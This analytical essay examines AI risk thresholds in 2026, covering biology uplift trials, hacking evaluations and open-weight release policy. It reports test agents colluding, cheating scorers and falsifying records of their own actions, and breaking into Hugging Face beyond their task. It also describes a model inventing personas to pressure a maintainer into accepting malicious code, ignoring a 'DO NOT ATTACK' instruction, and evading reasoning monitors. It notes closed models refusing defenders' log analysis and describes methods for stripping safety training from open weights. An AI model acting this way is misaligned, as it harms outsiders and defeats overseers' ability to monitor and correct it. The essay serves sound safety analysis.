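The largest public trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, they had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and of a kind used in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to pick.

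The researchers gave 77 randomly chosen people access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 could search the internet but couldn't use AI. The researchers had chosen in advance to measure how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did, against five in the internet group (6.6%), so AI gave no visible advantage on this measure.

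But so few people finished that the trial would most likely have missed the effect even if AI had doubled the success rate. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

The smaller differences mostly favour AI. In the AI group, 69% grew cells successfully, against 55% in the other group, a difference that just misses statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might hinder novices slightly or more than double their success. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

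The participants' experience suggests that the benefit was small because the models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

Novices gain much more when the work is all on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, against about 5% for novices with only the internet. The headline result, that AI made them 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, and the share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high. On a test of practical virology questions, the average score rose from 5% to 28% with AI.

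A model's high score on troubleshooting questions is weak evidence of what a person can do with its help at a laboratory bench. One of the laboratory trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), recalls that an OpenAI model from early 2025 beat 94% of virology experts on such questions in their own specialties. In the trial, 73 of the 77 people in the AI group didn't finish, even though they had models from that same year.

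People with training may gain more from AI. In a trial from Anthropic's 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists planned work on dangerous pathogens. Those who used AI scored 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37, though even the best plans had flaws. This matters because Anthropic's threshold covers people with basic technical training rather than complete beginners. However, there seems to be no comparable trial of trained people doing the laboratory work.

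### Setting a threshold without a clear result

Anthropic put its stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a month before the laboratory trial began. It could not have waited for the result, which came out in February 2026, when newer models had already overtaken the ones tested. Any long trial will have this problem as long as companies release models every few months.

A company that takes precautions relies on computer tests. Now that models pass those tests, it has to guess how much worse performance is in the laboratory, and then decide whether the possible harm justifies a filter.

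That last judgment depends on how many people novice attackers would otherwise kill, which no laboratory trial can measure. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model doubles the success of novice attackers. If they would otherwise kill 1,000 people a year, the model would cause 100 extra deaths a year in expectation. If they would otherwise kill one person a year, it would cause one extra death every ten years. The historical record fits the lower figure better, since very few people have died in biological attacks by amateurs. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, but the FBI concluded that an army scientist had sent them. However, a short record of small attacks is weak evidence about the chance of a pandemic.

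Better trials would still help. Researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. That would be expensive, but companies of this size could afford it. If such a trial found no benefit from current models, the strictest protections would be hard to defend except as a precaution against what future models might do.

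### Measured hacking ability

The best independent measurements of AI models' hacking ability come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on expert-level exercises that require a model to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed 73% of these exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

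AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second simulated network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

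With only ten attempts, luck alone would produce an improvement as large as the one from 3 to 6 almost one time in five, even if the two versions were equally good. Solving the second network is better evidence of progress. Simulated networks may also be easier to attack than real ones, where staff can notice an intruder and respond.

OpenAI tested Astra on real software. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected systems when given only a general goal.

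The evidence OpenAI published on 1 September is considerably stronger than its earlier statement that it could not rule out the Critical level. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed browser flaws. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and in an operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

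OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a company may gain from a reputation for powerful models. But the Critical finding also delayed the release and required the company to add safeguards. OpenAI was also reporting the two unknown browser flaws to the software's maintainers, who can check whether they are real.

The company released GPT-6 Astra two days later but reserved its most advanced hacking abilities for selected users. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its protections, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining requests would have had to get past other safeguards, such as classifiers.

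### Misuse and what restricted models add

Criminals and spies have already used AI for hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated its successes, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work.

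Sceptics can also cite this case, because the attackers relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools that anyone can download, and Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could check. AI seems to have saved the attackers labour rather than given them a new kind of attack, although saving labour matters if it lets one team attack thirty organisations at once.

A framework has to assess marginal risk, meaning what a particular model adds to the tools attackers already have. ARY News reported that some people dismissed Mythos as marketing hype. Some security experts also argued that withholding it achieved little because other models, including open-weight ones, could already find many of the same flaws. AISI's results partly support these experts, because Mythos Preview wasn't far ahead of other recent models on isolated tasks. Its lead was larger when it had to link many steps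 into one attack, which would otherwise take a skilled person days.

Even that lead was temporary. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and by September OpenAI had released a Critical-level model to the public. Restricting a model may therefore give defenders only a few months to repair their software. That could still be worthwhile, since attackers can't exploit a flaw that has already been fixed, whichever model they have.

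### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are systems that work through a task over many steps without supervision. It meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together on ways to cheat, and some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the rest. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the website for sharing models, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was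 outside their assigned task.

The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models. Hugging Face's chief executive believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

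In its technical report, OpenAI admits that an alert on 27 June led staff to agents that were using an internal system to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over that system. It added protections but restarted its hacking tests two days later. It didn't connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the break-in and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

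Other details make the incident less alarming. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5%. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but the outside investigators did not examine that claim. There were also far too many records for the three investigators to read themselves, so they had to rely on AI tools that were often unreliable.

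The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and a little over 7% of the transcripts contained small successful trials. Greenblatt writes that they seemed to be trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheating, and seldom to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but a method that fools an automatic scorer could also mislead a human investigator.

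### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI had a similar problem in the same month, although its agents didn't escape. It had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in 9 of that model's 43 runs.

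In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its volunteer maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI accepts that its set-up was partly to blame. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and errors in the instructions made some tasks look impossible. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

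The model's reasoning often stated that the maintainer was a character in the exercise, which could be offered in its defence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this defence for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. They edited the model's notes to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm someone real. It still attacked in every replay with all 16. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

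The defence is therefore weak. Järviniemi and colleagues call the behaviour "motivated reasoning", because the model's mistakes about the maintainer all supported continuing the task. They add that this could make the behaviour harder to catch, since a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept the excuse.

They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were being tested, so they may have become safer or only better at recognising a test.

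OpenAI's own tests rank its two models in the opposite order. When OpenAI tempted them to attack the systems around a difficult task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The two sets of tests offer different targets, and in AISI's scenarios Astra usually stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. A critic could reasonably conclude that nobody yet knows how often these models would misbehave in ordinary use. For the same reason, a company should be slow to declare a model safe because it passed one test.

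*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, though an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four cases. This suggests that such incidents are rare, though not as rare as four in 481 million, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to attack anyone.

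### From incidents to catastrophe

These incidents help answer two questions that were open two years ago. They count against the idea, implied by Andreessen's comparison of AI with a toaster, that an AI system can't pursue an aim nobody gave it. They also show that a large group of agents can organise itself and get past a leading company's defences.

The two incidents don't show that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass tests, and nobody has produced evidence that they had a goal of hurting people or taking power. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. To cause mass deaths, agents would have to do much more, such as keep operating when people tried to stop them and gain control of something deadly. Neither incident tested whether they could do this.

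Someone worried about extinction can reply that a very capable agent could cause it just by treating people as obstacles to its task, as Mythos 5 arguably treated the maintainer, even if it didn't want to harm them. But this reply extrapolates from the evidence to abilities that no current model has shown, and the objections to the longer argument still apply to that step.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected misaligned systems to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusted them with major ones. The summer's events fit that prediction fairly well, since the failures happened in tests and led to pauses and tighter controls. Their argument is weak in assuming that people will act on early failures, because OpenAI's staff saw a warning before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue.

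Later failures may be harder to spot. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra respects limits better than its predecessor but is less likely to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. A company that relies on reading a model's reasoning now has less reason to be confident in that method, although a model that can evade monitoring on request might never do so unasked.

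| Threat model | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Critics' strongest remaining point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps novices make biological weapons | Novices with AI got about three and a half times as many answers right on computer tests, and they got further in most laboratory steps. | In the largest laboratory trial, 5.2% finished the central tasks with AI and 6.6% without it. | Companies apply safeguards before any trial shows that novices can do the work, and the trials so far are too small to prove them wrong. |
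| AI helps people carry out serious cyberattacks | Mythos Preview completed simulated attacks from start to finish. Astra exploited unknown flaws in well-protected software. Spies have used Claude against real organisations. | The known attackers had limited success with mostly ordinary tools, and defenders can use the same abilities to repair software. | Other models catch up within months, so withholding one model adds little lasting protection. |
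| People lose control of AI agents | About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in AISI's tests, and sometimes did so in replays that included an explicit instruction not to. | The agents had safeguards turned off and some impossible tasks. They did limited damage and seem to have been trying to pass tests. | Nobody has observed the steps that lead from cheating on a test to mass deaths. |

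## Whether capability thresholds rule out open-weight release

Advocates of open models suspect that a capability threshold amounts to a ban on open release. OpenAI's framework comes close to banning open release of models above its thresholds, but lets the company release models below them openly. Google has kept the option of openly releasing a model even above a threshold, and Meta's framework falls between the two.

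### Safeguards that need the developer

A company that runs its own model can read every request, refuse some, ban a user, or switch the model off. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers after an order from the US Commerce Department, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). A company could not disable copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

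Most of the safeguards that OpenAI suggests for a High-capability model need this kind of control.

| Safeguard | Effect once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Lasts until someone retrains the model |
| Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model | May last, at least in part |
| Monitoring requests and blocking answers | None, because the developer never sees the requests |
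| Banning users who break the rules | None |
| Checking who users are before giving them access | None, because anyone can download or copy the file |
| Repairing newly found jailbreaks | None for the copies people already have |

*Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the open-model research group EleutherAI, makes the same point. It describes refusal training and input filters as "only even plausibly effective" when people use a model through a service that the model's developer monitors.

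Publishing a model's weights also defeats any requirement to protect them from theft, because anyone can then download them. OpenAI requires this protection for every model at the High level. For models that speed up AI research, it is the only safeguard the framework specifies at that level, so OpenAI could hardly publish one and still follow its own rules.

xAI's threshold, which measures how reliably a model refuses, has a different weakness. A published model could pass on the day of its release and fail as soon as someone had trained it to stop refusing.

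A capability threshold can make open-weight release harder without mentioning open models. A closed model can be capable of something dangerous and still be reasonably safe to offer, because the developer controls how people use it. Once the weights are published, safety depends almost entirely on what the model is unable to do. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, both just above a threshold for biological capabilities. One adds a filter to its online service and releases its model next month. The other wants to publish its weights, so it has to remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private.

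### What the frameworks allow

A company could follow any of three rules about open release:

- It never publishes the weights of a model above a threshold.
- It publishes a model if the model stays below the threshold even after testers have modified it as an attacker might.
- It publishes a model if doing so adds little to the danger from models that are already available.

Judging a model by the danger it adds and judging it by a capability threshold can lead to opposite decisions. If a model is above the threshold but three equally dangerous ones are already free to download, a company that considers only added danger can publish it, while a company that considers only the threshold can't. If a model is just below the threshold but far ahead of every other open model, only the company that uses the threshold can publish it.

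OpenAI's 2025 framework mostly follows the rule about modified models. Releasing an existing model's weights counts as a significant change that can require a new assessment, and the tests should then include retraining. Above the High level, the safeguard and security requirements amount to a ban on releasing weights in most cases, though OpenAI never states one. But the framework lists releasing weights among the kinds of access that could vary by user, which suggests that OpenAI might share them with a few trusted organisations.

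OpenAI's exception for careless rivals does little to allow open-weight release, because OpenAI would still have to be more protective than the rival. Publishing the weights of a similar model whose only safeguard was refusal training would barely meet that condition, since users could undo the training.

Google, which publishes the Gemma family of open models, gives itself much more discretion. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the April revision of the DeepMind framework, a model above a misuse threshold normally needs a recommended level of security for its weights. But the company can waive this if it judges that the benefits of open release "outweigh the risks" and that the remaining danger from misuse is acceptable. In assessing that danger, it may consider whether similar models with few protections are already public. The waiver applies even to the thresholds for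 automated AI research.

That is hard to describe as shutting out open models. People worried about safety have more reason to object, because Google doesn't specify how large the benefits must be or how it will measure them.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a 2026 rewrite of its earlier document, treats open release as one of several ways to deploy a model. Staff assess the model's risk before and after safeguards, considering how Meta plans to release it. If Meta later publishes the weights of a model it first released as closed, it must update its public report on the risks. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) confirms that the same standards apply to open and closed releases. Since an open release has fewer safeguards, the practical question is which safeguards count.

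Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights. It promises strong protections against weight theft once a model crosses its biological threshold, and it couldn't keep that promise for a model whose weights it had published. Its framework therefore effectively rules out open release above that threshold, but only for Anthropic.

Anthropic is more permissive about what other companies should do than many critics assume. In July 2026, after technology companies signed an open letter supporting open models, Anthropic denied ever having advocated a ban on them and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". It wants compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks the tests should determine whether an open model is more dangerous.

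Advocates of open models are correct that the burden of applying the same tests to everyone would fall mainly on them. A closed developer that gets a bad result can add a filter and try again, but an open developer can't rely on a filter. The unequal burden may be the right outcome if the published model is more dangerous.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, is the best documented attempt to apply a framework to an open release. The larger of its two models runs on a single high-end chip. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the models and that the company could not then add protections or withdraw access.

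OpenAI tested for this danger by modifying the model as an attacker might, since testing only the finished product would have missed it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained a version of the larger model that almost never refused unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to the web, and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

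The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below the High level.

| Area | Result for the modified model |
|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's own tests | One point better than o3 on one test, worse on the rest |
| Biology, tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open model DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking, professional-level puzzles | 3 percentage points below o3 |
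| Hacking, simulated networks | No successful attacks without hints, which was also true of o3 |

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the modified versions fell short of High. This was fairly clear for hacking, where Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Most of its failures came from poor general habits, such as wasting time or giving up on a promising approach, and further training in hacking barely helped.

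The biological results required more judgment. On questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print, every model OpenAI tested scored above 63%, a mark only the top fifth of PhD-level experts reach. But on a test of finding errors in published laboratory procedures, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. OpenAI gave weight to the second kind of result. That seems reasonable given how little AI helped novices in the laboratory trial that summer, although OpenAI couldn't have known its outcome.

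The company also showed its methods to outside reviewers, who made 22 recommendations. It acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. One result was a new test built from laboratory procedures that had never appeared online, so that the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because they had limited training data and gave the model simple tools. An underestimate matters more for an open model, because OpenAI can't tighten the safeguards after release. A developer that plans to release a model's weights therefore has good reason to leave a wider margin below the threshold.

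OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what other open models could do. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which the modified version of gpt-oss generally beat in biology. Then the Chinese models Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the testing, and OpenAI found that gpt-oss no longer advanced the field significantly. Because the rival models had not undergone the same hostile training, gpt-oss probably added less danger than the scores suggest.

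Still, it is odd that a model should become more acceptable to publish because someone else went first. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could bring open models to High or Critical capability. They recommend considering a model's absolute danger as well as the danger it adds.

### Open releases that frameworks have delayed

OpenAI may have delayed gpt-oss to run these tests. On 11 July 2025, Sam Altman announced that the company was delaying its open model, planned for the following week, because it needed more time to run safety tests and review "high-risk areas". OpenAI released the models on 5 August, about three weeks late.

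Altman didn't attribute the delay to the Preparedness Framework, but the framework called for this sort of testing before an open release, so it probably contributed. Qwen 3 Thinking came out during those three weeks, so the delay made gpt-oss look less dangerous by comparison.

No frontier developer appears to have announced that it cancelled an open release because of its framework. This is only weak evidence that the frameworks are harmless to open models, since a company can decide early on to keep a model closed and so have no open release to cancel. On 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that it treated as having High capability in biology. Publishing that model's weights would have been very hard to reconcile with OpenAI's framework, but the company had never proposed to do so.

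Meta used to publish its best models, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model inside its Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that, before safeguards, the model's chemical and biological abilities were likely in the "high risk" category. With safeguards, Meta considered the remaining risk acceptable. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the next version, rating the remaining risk "moderate or lower" in every area.

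Meta's protections for Muse Spark included filtered training data, safety training, automatic checks in the product and monitoring of live traffic. If Meta published the weights, people could run the model without the product checks or monitoring, and they could undo much of the safety training. Only the data filtering would reliably remain in effect. The high-risk rating would therefore have been a serious obstacle to publishing Muse Spark in April. The rating may not be why Meta kept the model closed, though, because a company can also earn more from a model that competitors can't copy.

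Meta has since returned to open release. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company had published Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. If version 1.2 is at least as capable in biology as the original, Meta can't justify publishing it with the safeguards it relied on in April. It would need evidence that the model remains acceptable after an attacker modifies it, as OpenAI provided for gpt-oss.

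The conflict will probably become more common, because OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology stays fixed as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. A rule that permits open release below a fixed threshold would then cover a shrinking share of the models people want to use.

### Safeguards built into the weights

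One way to release open weights under capability thresholds is to train a useful model that never learns the dangerous material. Refusal training teaches a model not to reveal that knowledge but leaves it in place, so retraining can easily make it accessible again.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), the paper by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues on which EleutherAI's post is based, tested this approach. The researchers filtered text about dual-use biology out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to teach the models the filtered material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly as much as 2,000 long books. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few dozen steps.

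This is a large improvement, but the attack used little compute. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes well under a day on one modern data-centre chip, whereas OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could spend over $1 million. Finding that much suitable text may be harder than the training. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool.

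Web search leaves a serious gap in safeguards that keep dangerous facts out of a model, because a model that reasons well may not need to remember a fact that it can look up. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing.

Partially filtering training data may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biological datasets when it trained gpt-oss, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability that was trained without this reduction. Removing all the text about a fact could still work, because a model can learn the fact from half as many examples but needs at least some. The comparison is rough, since the two models differed in other ways.

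A further drawback of filtering is that vaccine researchers lose the knowledge along with everyone else. A developer that wanted to serve them would have to train a second model on the full data. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to get both versions from one training run. The work is a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, and the method, called GRAM, works as follows:

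1. The developer adds a separate group of artificial neurons, called a module, for each sensitive subject.
2. When the model trains on ordinary text, it learns in the usual way.
3. When it trains on virology, it can draw on its general knowledge, but only the virology module changes.
4. After training, the developer can delete that module, and most of what the model learned about virology goes with it.

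One training run gives 16 versions of the model, because each of the four subjects can be present or absent. A company could publish the version with every sensitive module deleted and offer the full version to vetted laboratories through its own service.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports tests on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module removed the model's ability in an area about as well as filtering the training data would have, without making the model worse at other things. The knowledge was also about as hard to restore as it would have been after filtering. By contrast, a technique meant to erase knowledge after training only suppressed it, and a little retraining brought it back.

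The researchers repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap between having a module and lacking it widened, and restoring the knowledge became relatively harder. This is encouraging because a safeguard that weakened with size would be of little use at the frontier. But the larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as the largest model in the experiment.

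The researchers also measured how well the models predicted text about each subject, which isn't the same as how much those models could help someone carry out an attack. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

Both methods depend on separating dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. This is plausible for virology, which a model doesn't need in order to write a contract or check a tax return. It is less plausible for hacking, because finding and repairing a flaw in a program takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. If the two abilities can't be separated, a developer may have to choose between releasing a model that is worse at programming and releasing one that is good at hacking.

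## Whether open release raises or lowers risk

Publishing a model's weights gives the model to attackers and defenders alike, and nobody can take it back. Advocates of open models think that defenders gain more, or that leaving the strongest models with a few companies is worse than releasing them. Their case is reasonable for hacking, provided defenders get time to repair their software. It is much weaker for biological attacks, because a vaccine takes far longer to deliver than a software update.

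### Howard's argument about power

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was answering a proposal for safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of frontier models. He argues as follows:

1. Nobody can guarantee that people will never use a general-purpose model for harm, any more than they can for a computer or a pen.
2. The only way to prevent misuse is therefore to withhold the model and offer the public a restricted service.
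3. People with the full model have far more power than people with the service, because they can study it, retrain it and use it without limits.
4. Companies, governments and criminals will therefore train their own models, or get hold of existing ones through theft, bribery or blackmail.
5. The groups with full access may become more powerful than any state, while everyone else has the weakest version.

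This argument gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful, so Howard can accept many of the beliefs of people who worry about AI and still reject their remedy. He would instead regulate risky uses, for example by requiring checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

But publishing weights only partly solves his problem, because running the largest models takes expensive hardware and the leading companies keep their stronger models unreleased. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, points out that smaller developers lack the computing power to turn an open model into a better one. The writer, who works for a company that serves open models, wants to stop frontier development and thinks this doesn't require a ban on open weights. Open release protects customers from a supplier who might cut them off, but it doesn't give them models or hardware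 equal to the supplier's.

Howard also claimed that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. He could count a test as a use, but then rules about use would apply to the companies' development work, which he wanted to leave alone. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. That forecast looks far too low after a year in which AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

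### The July letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026, much of the industry publicly backed open-weight AI. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz were among the 25 original signatories of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, had just come close to the American frontier, and the US government was considering action against such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, which also noted that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

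Anthropic didn't sign, and on 27 July Amodei published Anthropic's reply.

| What the signatories claim for open weights | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| Access: start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models without training their own. | Agrees |
| Competition: more firms can offer models and services, which lowers prices. | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Control: customers keep their data, adapt the model and don't depend on one supplier. | Agrees |
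| Inspection: outsiders can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. | Doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop |
| Defence: defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. | Thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers, and worries most about biology |

The first three claims are about benefits, and someone can accept them all and still think a particular release too dangerous. The signatories concede the main drawback, which is that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models with their safety training deliberately removed.

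The claim about inspection relies on an only partly apt comparison with open-source software. A programmer can read the faulty lines in open-source code, fix them and send the fix to every user. Nobody can read billions of weights in that way, and an attacker has no reason to install the fixed version. Inspection is still valuable. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists several kinds of safety and security research that need the weights, although some others need the training data, which developers often withhold. The findings can make the next model safer, but they do little about the copies already in circulation.

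A good example supports the claim about defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models. The models refused because the material looked dangerous, according to Axios, so Hugging Face used open models on its own machines. A closed developer could exempt trusted defenders from its filters, but the exemption would need to be in place before an attack. One case doesn't establish that open release helps defenders more than attackers overall, and the abilities needed to read logs are less dangerous than those needed to break in.

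### Whether Amodei's conditions amount to a ban

Amodei wants compulsory testing of sufficiently capable models, tighter controls on chip exports to China, and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, an article on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) thinks Anthropic's position amounts to much the same thing as a ban. He paraphrases it as wanting to ban "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". He mainly attacks the proposed crackdown on distillation, arguing that if tests catch dangerous models however they were built, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. (Amodei's stated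 reason for the crackdown is to slow authoritarian states, which testing wouldn't do.) Masnick agrees that safety testing matters, but he expects compulsory tests to become paperwork that only the largest companies can afford.

The complaint about cost is weaker than it looks, since Amodei speaks favourably of proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The harder problem is what would happen to a model that failed testing, and Amodei doesn't specify what it would need to pass. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Alexander, 2026) calls Anthropic's position ambiguous, because Anthropic supports open models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If the government then blocked every model with such abilities, small open models would stay legal but nobody could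 lawfully publish a leading one. The law firm Mishcon de Reya correctly reads Anthropic's proposals as narrower than a ban, but they could soon have the same effect on the best open models.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, with China taking part. He also wants tests to settle whether openness favours attackers or defenders, but they can't do that. Tests can show that a model finds software flaws, but the answer also depends on how soon a hospital, for example, will install the repairs, which tests can't measure.

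### Marginal risk

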